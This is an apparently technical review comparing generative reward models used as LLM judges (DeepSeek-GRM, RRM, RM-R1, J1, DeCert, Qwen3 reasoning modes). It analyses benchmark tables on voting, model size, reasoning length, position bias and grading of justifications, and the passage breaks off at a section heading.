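| DeepSeek-GRM before reinforcement learning | 68.8% | 67.8% | 69.3% | – |
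| Critique-out-Loud, retrained | 68.7% | 68.5% | 68.8% | – |
| "LLM-as-a-Judge" baseline | 67.8% | 67.0% | 67.6% | – |

DeepSeek-GRM scores 69.9% with greedy decoding, which a developer who wants only one judgment would use. Voting over eight samples adds 0.7 points to that score for eight times the computation, and voting over 32 adds 1.1 points for 32 times. The gains are larger, at 2.7 and 3.1 points, when measured from a single random sample, because random sampling scores two points lower than greedy decoding. Filtering the votes with the meta model raises the gains over greedy decoding to 2.1 and 2.9 points, so the filter contributes more than the voting does.

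The flattening after eight votes is typical. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the judge's verdict over 50 trials. Further votes mostly confirm the judge's usual verdict, even when it is consistently wrong.

Liu and colleagues credit SPCT with making the judge scale better, since voting adds 2.7 points after reinforcement learning and only 1.5 before it. But the gains over greedy decoding are nearly the same, at 0.7 points after and 0.5 before. A single random sample was hardly better after reinforcement learning than before. The training improved the judge's most probable and average judgments, but individual samples remained noisy, so voting had more to correct.

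Variety among the principles is also a doubtful explanation for the gain from voting. The judge without principles scored 67.5% with greedy decoding and 68.0% with eight votes. Principles therefore add about 2.5 points at either setting, but voting adds nearly as much without them as with them. The "LLM-as-a-Judge" baseline offers similar evidence. Liu and colleagues did not merely prompt this model but put it through both training stages. It also writes weighted criteria for each question, but then names the better answer instead of scoring both. Its eight-vote result is slightly below its greedy one. Weighting its votes by the probability of the chosen answer raised the result from 67.6% to 68.1%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from summing graded scores, which preserve how strongly each judgment favors an answer.

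### Can samples replace size?

The paper's boldest claim is that more samples can do better than a larger model, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on RewardBench.

| Judge | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, greedy | 86.0% |
| 236-billion-parameter version, greedy | 85.3% |
| 671-billion-parameter version, greedy | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 8 votes with meta model | 89.8% |
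| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes with meta model | 90.4% |

With 32 votes, the 27-billion-parameter judge matched one 25 times its size, but the larger judges had much less training. Because of limited resources, Liu and colleagues trained them on only 50,000 filtered judgments, without reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 84.5%, 3.9 points below the largest model. The judges also come from different model families, and the one with 236 billion parameters scored below the one with 27 billion, so these results can't isolate the effect of size.

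The choice of benchmark also favors voting. Compared with greedy decoding, 32 votes added 2.5 points on RewardBench but only 0.6 or 0.7 on each of the other three tests. We can't tell from this experiment whether the small judge would have caught up with the large one on those three.

Voting does not save computation here either. The 671-billion-parameter judge is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, gives that number as 37 billion for V3.2, a later model of the same total size. Gemma uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token. If the judgments are equally long, 32 votes therefore take about 23 times as much computation as one judgment by the large model, and eight votes take about six times as much, before counting the meta model. Voting does require less memory and avoid a huge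 training run, and eight parallel votes add little waiting time.

Liu and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 84.9%, below the 236-billion-parameter judge, and they concluded that long reasoning does not significantly improve a general judge. The evidence for that was thin, because R1 had no training as a judge and they ran it on only 300 items to save money, which leaves a standard error of about two points. R1 scored 95.6% on the reasoning section, the best of any model compared, and its overall score was held down mainly by its 73.3% on safety. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists a 32-billion-parameter judge that combines R1's style of reasoning with training in judging. That judge scored 90.9% on RewardBench, including 91.1% on safety, against 86.0% overall for DeepSeek-GRM with greedy decoding.

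### Where scalar models stayed ahead

On PPE's checkable tasks, a scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained on nearly the same preference data scored 66.7%. DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%, or 60.4% with 32 votes and 63.2% with the meta model. The gap was widest on programming problems, where the scalar model scored 68.8% and DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1%, or 49.9% with 32 votes. These items are pairs, so random guessing would score about 50%.

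DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on the checkable tasks rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when it was given the correct answer for comparison. It can evidently match an answer against a solution but often cannot work out the solution itself. Liu and colleagues suspect that scalar models detect hidden features of correct reasoning that a written critique misses. The meta model may use the same features, since it is a scalar model that receives the answers along with the judgment. About two thirds of the meta model's gain on these tasks came from IFEval, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.4%, and it barely helped on programming.

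The scalar model had a weakness too, judging only 51.0% of RMB's harmlessness pairs correctly, compared with 76.1% for DeepSeek-GRM. Averaged over all four tests, DeepSeek-GRM with greedy decoding scored 1.3 points higher than the scalar model.

Later comparisons do not consistently favor generative judges over scalar models. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM on five benchmarks. It averaged 65.2%, compared with 76.5% for an 8-billion-parameter scalar model. Their own 8-billion-parameter generative judge reached 79.4% after training on 30,000 examples, a small fraction of what DeepSeek had used, though it started from a newer base model. In *Skill-RM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 85.6% on three recent benchmarks. A prompted 27-billion-parameter judge averaged 83.9% on the same benchmarks, and 86.2%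 with a more elaborate procedure.

*Beyond Length Scaling* also tested breadth directly by training judges on critiques that merged the principles from several samples. Compared with training on ordinary critiques, this raised accuracy on preference items from 68.2% to 69.3% but lowered it on correctness items from 72.2% to 70.2%.

### Whether the principles or the critiques fail

To understand DeepSeek-GRM's failures, Liu and colleagues read ten of its errors from each benchmark. They judged most of the principles correct and attributed the failures to the critiques, which went wrong on counting, pattern matching and expert knowledge. Some errors came from badly chosen weights, and a few from dubious labels. In one case, a user complained that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply were wrong. One answer admitted that it had no live data and explained where to look, while the other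 gave a new list of "real-time" prices. DeepSeek-GRM rated the first answer higher, 7 to 5, which was a mistake according to the benchmark's label.

Later work attributes more of the errors to the principles. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one tends to look better, and had experts write criteria for each question without seeing the answers. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 58.0% of the time with its own criteria and 85.3% with the experts' criteria. All seven models tested had a gap of 22 to 28 points. In one example, a user asks what $120,000 in savings will amount to after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The experts' criteria favor the answer that asks for the rate, while the machine-written criteria favor one that assumes 3% and calculates a total.

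This supports DeepSeek's pilot result on a much larger scale, and it counts against the idea that sampling more principles will cover what a single set misses. When the number of sampled sets of criteria rose from 4 to 32, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% and GPT-4o mini fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. However, these models had been prompted to write criteria but not trained to do so. DeepSeek had some evidence that training helps, since GPT-4o scored 2.2 points higher on hard chat and 2.7 higher on IFEval with DeepSeek-GRM's principles than with its own. Models can apparently supply good criteria, as in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), where machine-written criteria chosen to separate good answers from bad ones brought an open model to 82.8% on the same benchmark, against 83.1% with human criteria.

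Several groups have therefore replaced the bare +1/−1 rule with a check on the judge's text. *R-Align* (2026) uses a second model to test whether the judge's reasoning agrees with a reference explanation, and rewards the judge for valid reasoning as well as the right choice. This second model resembles DeepSeek's meta model, but is used in training rather than to filter votes. DeepSeek took a similar approach in mathematics, where DeepSeekMath-V2 penalises a verifier for reporting errors that do not exist, according to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026). In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge that must propose its own criteria learns from a copy of itself that is given an expert's criteria.

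Liu and colleagues tested their judge only on fixed benchmarks and warned that the compute it needed would hinder large-scale use in reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek has since replaced scalar reward models with a generative one, guided by rubrics, for reinforcement learning on tasks without checkable answers. The policy itself scores the answers, so no separate judge is needed, and it improves as a judge during the same training.

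## Judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length

DeepSeek had tested long reasoning with R1, a model not trained as a judge. In May 2025, three groups trained language models as judges by letting them reason freely about two answers and using reinforcement learning to reward them for picking the better one. The resulting judges were RRM (*Reward Reasoning Model*, 2025), RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, *RM-R1*, 2025) and J1 (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, *J1*, 2025).

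### The reward and the starting point

RRM, RM-R1 and J1 each read a question and two answers, write out their reasoning and name a winner. RRM and RM-R1 receive +1 for naming the labeled winner and −1 otherwise, while J1 receives 1 or 0. All three train with GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, so both scales should lead to the same updates. Yet when Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts, their 8-billion-parameter judge fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice small errors and avoid favoring an answer for its style. That drop is probably chance variation between training runs, so gaps of two or three points between recipes may mean little.

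The groups differed more in what the judge had learned before reinforcement learning. RRM starts from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, so they already reason at length. J1 starts from ordinary Llama chat models. Neither method first trains its models on examples of judging.

Chen and colleagues trained judges in two ways, one of which resembles RRM's. In the other, they first trained ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models to imitate judgments written by other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning for about 8,700 pairs but chose wrongly on roughly a quarter of them, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those with the correct choice in its prompt. The Qwen models were then trained with reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs.

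RM-R1's prompt for the chat models also imposes some structure. The judge first classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes weighted criteria and justifies them, much like DeepSeek-GRM. For reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution. Chen and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time to the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Version of RM-R1 (32 billion parameters) | RewardBench |
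|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 89.5% |
| + writes criteria | 90.1% |
| + classifies the task first | 90.8% |
| + imitation before reinforcement learning | 91.4% |

They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. However, the components other than imitation already account for 5.0 of the 5.6 points. Imitation raised the chat score from 92.3% to 95.3% but lowered the reasoning score from 96.3% to 95.2%. Imitation may matter more when the judge is used to train a policy, which Meta tested later.

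The training pairs also came from different sources. RRM used about 420,000 pairs, some with labels from GPT-4o and some with answers that a program had checked. J1 used only 22,000, all synthetic. For chat questions, Whitehouse and colleagues got the worse answer by having a model distort the question and answer the distorted version. For mathematics, they sampled solutions that reached the wrong result.

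### Position bias

RRM's prompt tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, but neither its reward nor RM-R1's penalizes sensitivity to order. Of the three, only J1 addresses position bias during training.

Training the 8-billion-parameter J1 on each pair in both orders barely changed how often its verdict depended on the order of the answers. On PPE's checkable tasks, swapping the answers changed the verdict on 36.8% of pairs, compared with 36.7% when training used one random order. A stricter reward, which credits a verdict only if the judge also chooses correctly with the answers swapped, reduced these reversals to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%.

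Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise J1, which sees one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. Their data contained only pairs, without scores, so they rewarded the judge when it scored the better answer higher. The order of the answers can't bias this judge, but it can give both the same score, which it did on 9.4% of pairs. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 43.9% for the best pairwise version, which had to be right in both orders to count as correct. Breaking the ties at random would raise the pointwise judge to about 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's accuracy in a single order. Pointwise training therefore made the verdicts more consistent but not much more accurate.

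### Ranking many answers with a pairwise judge

Pointwise J1 can rank any number of answers by scoring each one. RM-R1 and RRM compare exactly two answers at a time, so choosing the best of eight requires combining several comparisons. *Reward Reasoning Model* tests two ways to combine them.

In a knockout tournament, the judge compares answers in random pairs, then pairs the winners, and repeats until one answer is left. With n answers this takes only n − 1 comparisons, or seven for eight answers, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. If only one of eight answers is correct and the judge picks it with probability 0.9 in each match, that answer wins all three rounds only 73% of the time.

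In a round robin, the judge compares every pair of answers, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n answers, or 28 for eight. The wins and losses are then converted into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. As in the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic function of the gap between two ratings predicts the chance of winning. The ratings provide the score that GRPO requires for each answer, and a single loss lowers an answer's rating only slightly.

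Both methods can use several votes per match. In the test below, RRM chose among eight solutions to each MATH problem, all written by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

| Method | Judgments per problem | RRM-7B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one vote per match | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Elo, one vote per match | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Knockout, eight votes per match | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
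| Elo, eight votes per match | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

Taking the most common final answer, without a judge, scores 86.8%, and a perfect judge would score 91.7%. With the larger judge, the tournament with the fewest judgments therefore closes about two thirds of this gap. Using 32 times as many judgments adds only half a percentage point.

### How the three compare

All three groups report RewardBench scores, but their other tests overlap only partly. The table's PPE column averages scores on three of the PPE sets with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), MATH and GPQA (graduate-level science). All scores are for one judgment per pair.

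| Judge | Starting model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE, three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 7B | Qwen2.5 chat | 85.2% | 70.2% | – |
| RM-R1 14B | Qwen2.5 chat | 88.2% | 76.1% | – |
| RM-R1 32B | Qwen2.5 chat | 91.4% | 79.1% | – |
| RM-R1 7B | Qwen trained on R1 outputs | 80.1% | 72.4% | – |
| RM-R1 14B | Qwen trained on R1 outputs | 88.9% | 81.5% | – |
| RM-R1 32B | Qwen trained on R1 outputs | 90.9% | 83.9% | – |
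| RRM 7B | Qwen trained on R1 outputs | 82.2% | – | 70.8% |
| RRM 32B | Qwen trained on R1 outputs | 91.2% | – | 80.7% |
| J1 8B | Llama 3.1 chat | 85.7% | 73.4% | 62.9% |
| J1 70B | Llama 3.3 chat | 93.3% | 82.7% | 77.0% |

(*Reward Reasoning Model* prints 70.3% for the PPE average of its smaller judge, but the three scores it gives average 70.8%.)

One 70-billion-parameter scalar model outscored these judges on RewardBench, with 95.1%. On RM-Bench, the same model scored 70.9%, 13 points below the best RM-R1 model. The gap is largest in mathematics, where RM-R1 reached 91.8% and no scalar model in the comparison passed 72%. DeepSeek's scalar model had beaten DeepSeek-GRM on similar material, so training a judge to solve the problem first seems to fix generative judges' weakness there.

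Small gaps between rows are weak evidence that one judge is better than another, because a model's scores can change by several points when it is rerun. When Zhang and colleagues reran the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 for *Beyond Length Scaling*, it scored 82.3% on RewardBench and 75.1% on RM-Bench, while its developers report 85.2% and 70.2%.

### What a larger judge adds

Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the RM-R1 judges built on chat models score 73.9%, 77.8% and 81.2% at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each increase in size adds between three and four points, with little sign of flattening. The versions built on R1's outputs start lower and flatten sooner, scoring 69.2%, 79.6% and 81.5%. RRM gains 9.0 points on RewardBench between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and 9.9 on the three PPE sets.

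Chen and colleagues also argue that larger models benefit more from this training. They fit a straight line to the relative improvement at three model sizes, extend it to 72 billion parameters, and describe a scaling law, but three points are weak evidence for one. J1's results give mixed support. On PPE's checkable tasks, training added 4.5 points to the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.2 to the 70-billion one. On RewardBench, it added 16.2 points to the smaller model and 7.9 to the larger one, which had less room to improve because it started at 85.4%.

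### What longer reasoning adds

The clearest figures are for the change from no reasoning to some. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes a direct judge, built from the same starting models and trained on the same data as its reasoning judges, but trained to give its verdict immediately.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 7B | 86.0% | 69.7% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
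| RRM, 7B | 87.7% | 70.4% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 82.2% |
| Direct, 32B | 96.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| RRM, 32B | 94.7% | 81.1% | 90.7% | 98.3% | 91.2% |

Reasoning raises scores on reasoning items by 7 to 10 points. Its effects elsewhere are mixed, with losses of 4.8 points on safety for the small judge and 4.0 on hard chat for the large one. At 32 billion parameters, the overall gain shrinks to 0.8 points.

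As a control, RM-R1 fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter chat model on the full data to give verdicts without reasoning. This direct judge scored 90.9% on RewardBench, half a point below the reasoning model, but trailed it by 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB, which tests everyday scenarios with little mathematics. The direct judge may have overfitted to its training pairs, since a version trained on only 9,000 examples scored a point higher on RMB. If so, reasoning helps partly by improving transfer to unfamiliar material, as Mahan and colleagues had found in 2024.

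The evidence beyond that first step is thinner. Chen and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 five times, with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and tested each version under the limit it had trained with. *Reward Reasoning Model* takes already trained judges of three sizes and cuts off their reasoning at different points, leaving 100 tokens for the verdict. Both papers describe steady improvement with larger budgets, but they show it in curves without stating the size of each gain. Cutting off a judge that has learned to reason at length also handicaps it, so the results are weak evidence of how a judge trained to be brief would perform. Training a separate version for each limit avoids this problem.

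J1 could generate up to 4,096 tokens, but during training its pairwise versions settled at around 500 and its pointwise version at 300 to 400. With judgments this short, the 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 60.0% on JudgeBench. DeepSeek trained the same Llama starting model on 800,000 of R1's long solutions, and it scored 46.0%. Training to judge evidently helped more than training to reason at length in general. R1 itself scored 68.9%, but it is much larger, at 671 billion parameters.

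### What more votes add

| Judge | Test | One judgment | Votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM 7B | RewardBench | 82.2% | 16 | 84.8% |
| RRM 32B | RewardBench | 91.2% | 16 | 91.9% |
| RRM 7B | PPE pairs, three sets | 70.8% | 5 | 72.4% |
| RRM 32B | PPE pairs, three sets | 80.7% | 5 | 81.7% |
| J1 8B, pairwise | PPE, all checkable tasks | 59.2% | 32 | 61.9% |
| J1 70B, pairwise | PPE, all checkable tasks | 72.9% | 32 | 73.7% |
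| J1 8B, pointwise | PPE, all checkable tasks | 53.8% | 32 | 60.7% |
| J1 70B, pointwise | PPE, all checkable tasks | 65.0% | 32 | 74.8% |

For pairwise judges, voting adds one to three points at the smaller size and about one at the larger, because larger judges make fewer random errors for voting to correct. Pointwise J1 gains by far the most, mainly because averaging its scores breaks ties. The 70-billion-parameter version gave equal scores to 13.7% of pairs, and each tie counted as an error. Deciding those pairs by coin toss would already raise accuracy to about 71.9%, so better judgment accounts for roughly three points of the gain. With averaging, the pointwise judge is still slightly more accurate than the pairwise one with 32 votes, and much more accurate on programming problems (81.9% against 66.5%), where DeepSeek-GRM is weak.

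The RRM results also allow a cleaner comparison of voting and model size than DeepSeek's. Five votes by the 7-billion-parameter judge use about as much computation as one judgment by the 32-billion one, if the judgments are equally long. On the PPE pairs, the small judge with five votes scores 72.4% and the large one with a single judgment scores 80.7%. In a knockout among 32 answers to the same kinds of question, they score 68.2% and 77.4%. The small judge was at a disadvantage because its training mix left out most of the pairs with checkable answers. J1's small judge had no such disadvantage, but with 32 votes the 8-billion-parameter version still scores 11 points below the 70-billion version, despite using over three times the computation.

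### Using the judges to train policies

*Reward Reasoning Model* tests its judges on fixed benchmarks and also uses them to train policies. In one experiment, the 32-billion-parameter RRM supplied the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, the RRM compared each answer with four random opponents, and the resulting Elo ratings served as rewards. The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA rose steadily during training, even though it was never given correct answers. Both benchmarks are scored against known answers, so the measured gain does not depend on the judge's assessment.

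In a second experiment, three judges labeled the same 80,000 pairs, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with DPO on each set of labels. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 18.3 to 51.9 with GPT-4o's labels, 53.8 with the small RRM's and 55.4 with the large RRM's. The two RRMs are 9 points apart on RewardBench, but the policies trained on their labels are only 1.6 points apart on Arena-Hard, which is within the margin of error.

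### Matching the form of reasoning to the task

RRM's losses on safety and hard chat suggest that more reasoning of one kind can distract a judge. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in March 2026 by separating breadth, which means checking an answer against many criteria, from depth, which means solving the problem and then checking the answer against that solution.

One example is a question in Japanese about whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, with one detailed answer in English and another answer in Japanese. The deep judge focused on the history and chose the English answer, while the broad judge identified the language mismatch. Another question asks which chemical reaction is most likely. The broad judge preferred a longer answer that covers every option but gets the chemistry wrong, while the deep judge worked out the right reaction and rejected that answer.

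To build training examples, Zhang and colleagues had a language model split ordinary critiques into units, each with a criterion, an assessment and a partial verdict. To make broad critiques, they merged the units of two independent critiques and removed duplicates. To make deep critiques, they had the model solve the task and rewrite up to three assessments in light of its solution. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 9,000 examples, using broad critiques for matters of preference and deep ones for matters of correctness. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 21,000 pairs, with a reward based only on the final verdict. For comparison, they trained other judges on only one of the two forms or on ordinary critiques.

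| Training examples | Preference, after fine-tuning | Correctness, after fine-tuning | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critiques | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Breadth only | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Depth only | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Each form for its own kind of task | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

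After fine-tuning, depth helps on correctness and hurts on preferences, the opposite of breadth. The mixture beats both specialists, and its judgments average 731 tokens, between 702 for depth and 824 for breadth.

After reinforcement learning, the judge trained only on depth catches up with the breadth judge on preferences and stays 6.2 points ahead on correctness. The penalty for using the wrong form therefore persists for breadth but largely disappears for depth, a difference the paper's headline claim omits. Matching the form to the task still works best, but it beats depth alone by only 1.6 points on preferences and 1.0 on correctness.

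Reinforcement learning also made the judge better at matching form to task. It used the intended form on 73% of test items after fine-tuning and 95% after reinforcement learning, although form was not part of the reward. RM-R1 had achieved something similar through an instruction to classify the task first, which raised its reasoning score on RewardBench from 94.2% to 96.3%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two categories are coarse. A research report, for example, needs both sound deduction and good writing, and a judge that has learned to choose one form may evaluate it badly. Their test of DPO training also shows that a large gap between judges can produce only a small gap between the policies trained on their choices. Their judge led the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM by 14 points on benchmarks, but the policy trained with their judge averaged 12.1% on two tests of instruction-following,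 compared with 11.1% for the one trained with DeepSeek-GRM and 5.3% before training.

### Why rewarding the verdict can teach poor reasons

All the systems above reward the verdict and leave the reasoning to look after itself. The expected reward for one pair shows what this omits:

expected reward = P(right verdict) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(right verdict | reasoning)

where the sum runs over everything the judge might write. Reasoning matters only through its effect on the verdict. As Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, point out, two judges that are right equally often earn the same reward, even if one argues well and the other badly.

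Guessing teaches a judge little, since guesses bring penalties as often as rewards. A shortcut that predicts the label is more dangerous. Chen and colleagues found one in a popular preference dataset, where in about 30% of the data the rejected answers always contained a formatting marker that the accepted ones never had. A judge relying on that marker would earn full reward on those examples whatever it wrote about accuracy or clarity. They removed this part of the data, but cues such as length or tidy layout are harder to find.

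Their comparison of two 14-billion-parameter judges illustrates what such cues might do. The judges chose between two answers to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer listed eleven symptoms, some of them doubtful, and the other explained seven. The judge trained by reinforcement learning alone set relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity as its criteria, left out accuracy, and chose the longer list. RM-R1, which had first been trained to imitate Claude and o3, gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer. Its reasoning was still imperfect, because it dismissed vision loss as untypical although the disease can damage the retina.

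GRPO also learns nothing from a group of equal rewards, so when every sampled judgment of a pair reaches the right verdict, training does not favor good reasons over bad ones.

### Grading the grounds as well as the verdict

Sun and colleagues designed their method, DeCert, to use exactly those cases. Unlike R-Align, it needs no reference explanation. For each pair, GPT-4o writes three judgments and Qwen3-8B writes five. Other language models then help grade the reasoning in each on three scales from 0 to 1:

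- **Soundness** measures whether the claims are true and follow from one another. A conclusion scores no higher than its weakest premise.
- **Coverage** measures how many of the important differences the judgment mentions. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six of them without seeing any judgment.
- **Decision support** measures whether the verdict follows from the verified claims, even if every criterion left open counts against it.

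The quality Q is the cube root of the product of the three, so a zero on any scale makes Q zero. With O = 1 for a right verdict and O = 0 for a wrong one, the total is

total = (O + 0.5 × Q) / 1.5

A right verdict therefore scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33, however well the judgment is written. Sun and colleagues use the best and worst judgments of each pair as training data for DPO. When all eight verdicts are right, they keep the best and worst only if their Q values differ by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs come from cases where all eight verdicts are right.

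One such pair concerns how many hours light needs to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. The first answer correctly gives 6.62 hours. The second divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and arrives at about five minutes. Both judgments favor the first answer, so a reward based only on the verdict would be the same for both. One judgment identifies the faulty conversion and has a Q of 0.98. The other calls the five-minute figure factually correct and favors the first answer mostly for its presentation. It has a Q of 0.49, with full marks for decision support but only 0.23 for soundness.

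Sun and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models this way and compared them with versions trained on verdicts alone, using the same source data.

| Starting model | Training signal | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Verdict only | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | Verdict and grounds | 67.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 | Verdict only | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3 | Verdict and grounds | 76.2% | 52.0% |

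Position bias also fell, although nothing in the training targeted it. The Llama judge was right in both orders on 60.0% of held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, up from 45.2% before any training. A judge that has to point to a specific error has less opportunity to choose based on position.

The written reasons also improved. Conclusions that did not follow from the argument fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Vague claims of correctness without evidence fell less, from 35.0% to 25.1%, and remained common. In another test, Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point. The Llama judge adjusted its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%.

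The accuracy gains were measured only against a baseline that also used DPO but was trained on verdicts alone. J1 started from the same Llama model and used reinforcement learning with a reward for the verdict only. It scored 73.4% on RM-Bench, 6.4 points above DeCert's Llama judge, and 42.0% on JudgeBench, about the same as that judge. Grading the grounds clearly improves a given training recipe, but nobody has yet shown that it beats a better recipe without it, or what it would add to one.

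The graders also have weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini's lists contain only 29% of the important issues that human annotators found, and GPT-4o's do no better. When Sun and colleagues deleted key points from judgments, Q fell noticeably in 67% of cases, compared with 90% when they inserted fabricated evidence. They also caution that a sound written argument may not be what produced the verdict.

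## Where longer reasoning and more votes help a judge, and where they stop

RRM's reasoning judges beat the direct ones mainly on reasoning items, but the two kinds of judge had different training. Hybrid models allow a cleaner comparison because a developer can switch their reasoning on or off without changing any weights. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes in Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

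### One model, two modes

The judges compared pairs of answers from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, using nearly the same prompt with reasoning on and off. Even with reasoning off, they wrote a short explanation before naming the winner. The experiment therefore measures how much a long chain of reasoning adds to a short explanation, and may understate how much it adds to a verdict with no explanation.

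| Qwen3 judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Tokens, relative to off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19.1× |
| 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3× |
| 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4× |

The smallest judge gains the most from reasoning but still scores below the 4-billion-parameter judge without reasoning. If the two models' short explanations are about equally long, the larger judge also uses an eighth of the computation. But doubling the size from 4 to 8 billion parameters adds only 0.2 points, while reasoning adds 4.5.

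The gains were largest in mathematics and coding, where they also took the least compute relative to their size. Judgments on safety and knowledge items improved little, and some got worse. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports results by section of RewardBench for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models judged each pair of responses in both orders. The benchmark's reasoning section consists of mathematics and code.

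| RewardBench section | 1.7B, off → on | Computation | 4B, off → on | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5% → 93.0% | 1.3× | 95.1% → 96.1% | 1.5× |
| Hard chat | 46.6% → 60.1% | 1.6× | 60.1% → 78.8% | 1.9× |
| Safety | 71.6% → 71.7% | 1.3× | 84.2% → 87.7% | 1.5× |
| Reasoning | 65.8% → 86.9% | 2.9× | 77.1% → 96.1% | 2.5× |

At 4 billion parameters, scores on hard chat improve almost as much as scores on mathematics and code, so the benefit extends to other items with a subtle flaw to find. A model must also already have some ability at the task to benefit. The 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 51.5% to 70.3% on the reasoning section but stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety in both modes.

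The two papers' compute figures look very different because the papers measure different things. Jayarao and colleagues count all the computation, including reading the prompt and both answers, which takes the same amount in either mode. Zhang and colleagues count the tokens that the judge generates. A model reads its input in parallel but generates tokens one at a time, so the increase in waiting time is closer to Zhang and colleagues' larger figures.

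For safety, a short written rubric worked better than reasoning. It raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's score from 84.2% to 95.3% and the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 71.6% to 84.5%, using about 1.3 times the computation. The rubrics describe what a proper refusal contains and penalize refusing harmless requests. Reasoning lets a judge check a calculation by redoing it, but doesn't let it deduce a developer's refusal policy from the two answers.

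Three votes without reasoning used three times the computation of one, more than reasoning used for either judge in any section. They changed these two judges' scores by between −1.0 and +2.1 points. Reasoning also reduced position bias. When the answers were swapped, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict on an average of 91.3% of pairs with reasoning, compared with 83.4% without it.

### What the extra tokens do

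Zhang and colleagues read individual judgments and found that reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something. One JudgeBench problem requires counting the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. There are eight, one from each of the seven multiples of 7 and an extra one from 49. With reasoning off, the judge preferred an answer that miscounted the factors from 49, because its explanation was more detailed, but it did the count and chose the correct answer when reasoning was on.

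Reasoning is unnecessary when the difference between two answers is obvious. In one example, two answers explained why Mars looks red, one citing iron oxide and the other copper oxide. The judge chose correctly both with and without reasoning.

Reasoning can also make a judge less accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the judge bringing in irrelevant considerations. Their example is a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. With reasoning off, the judge chose the response that picked option D, which was correct. With reasoning on, it decided that the right option was I, which mentions a 128 Hz tuning fork, and rejected the correct response. This looks at least as much like a gap in medical knowledge as a loss of focus. More reasoning can't supply a fact that the model lacks, which may be why it helps so little on knowledge questions.

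### Reasoning on some items only

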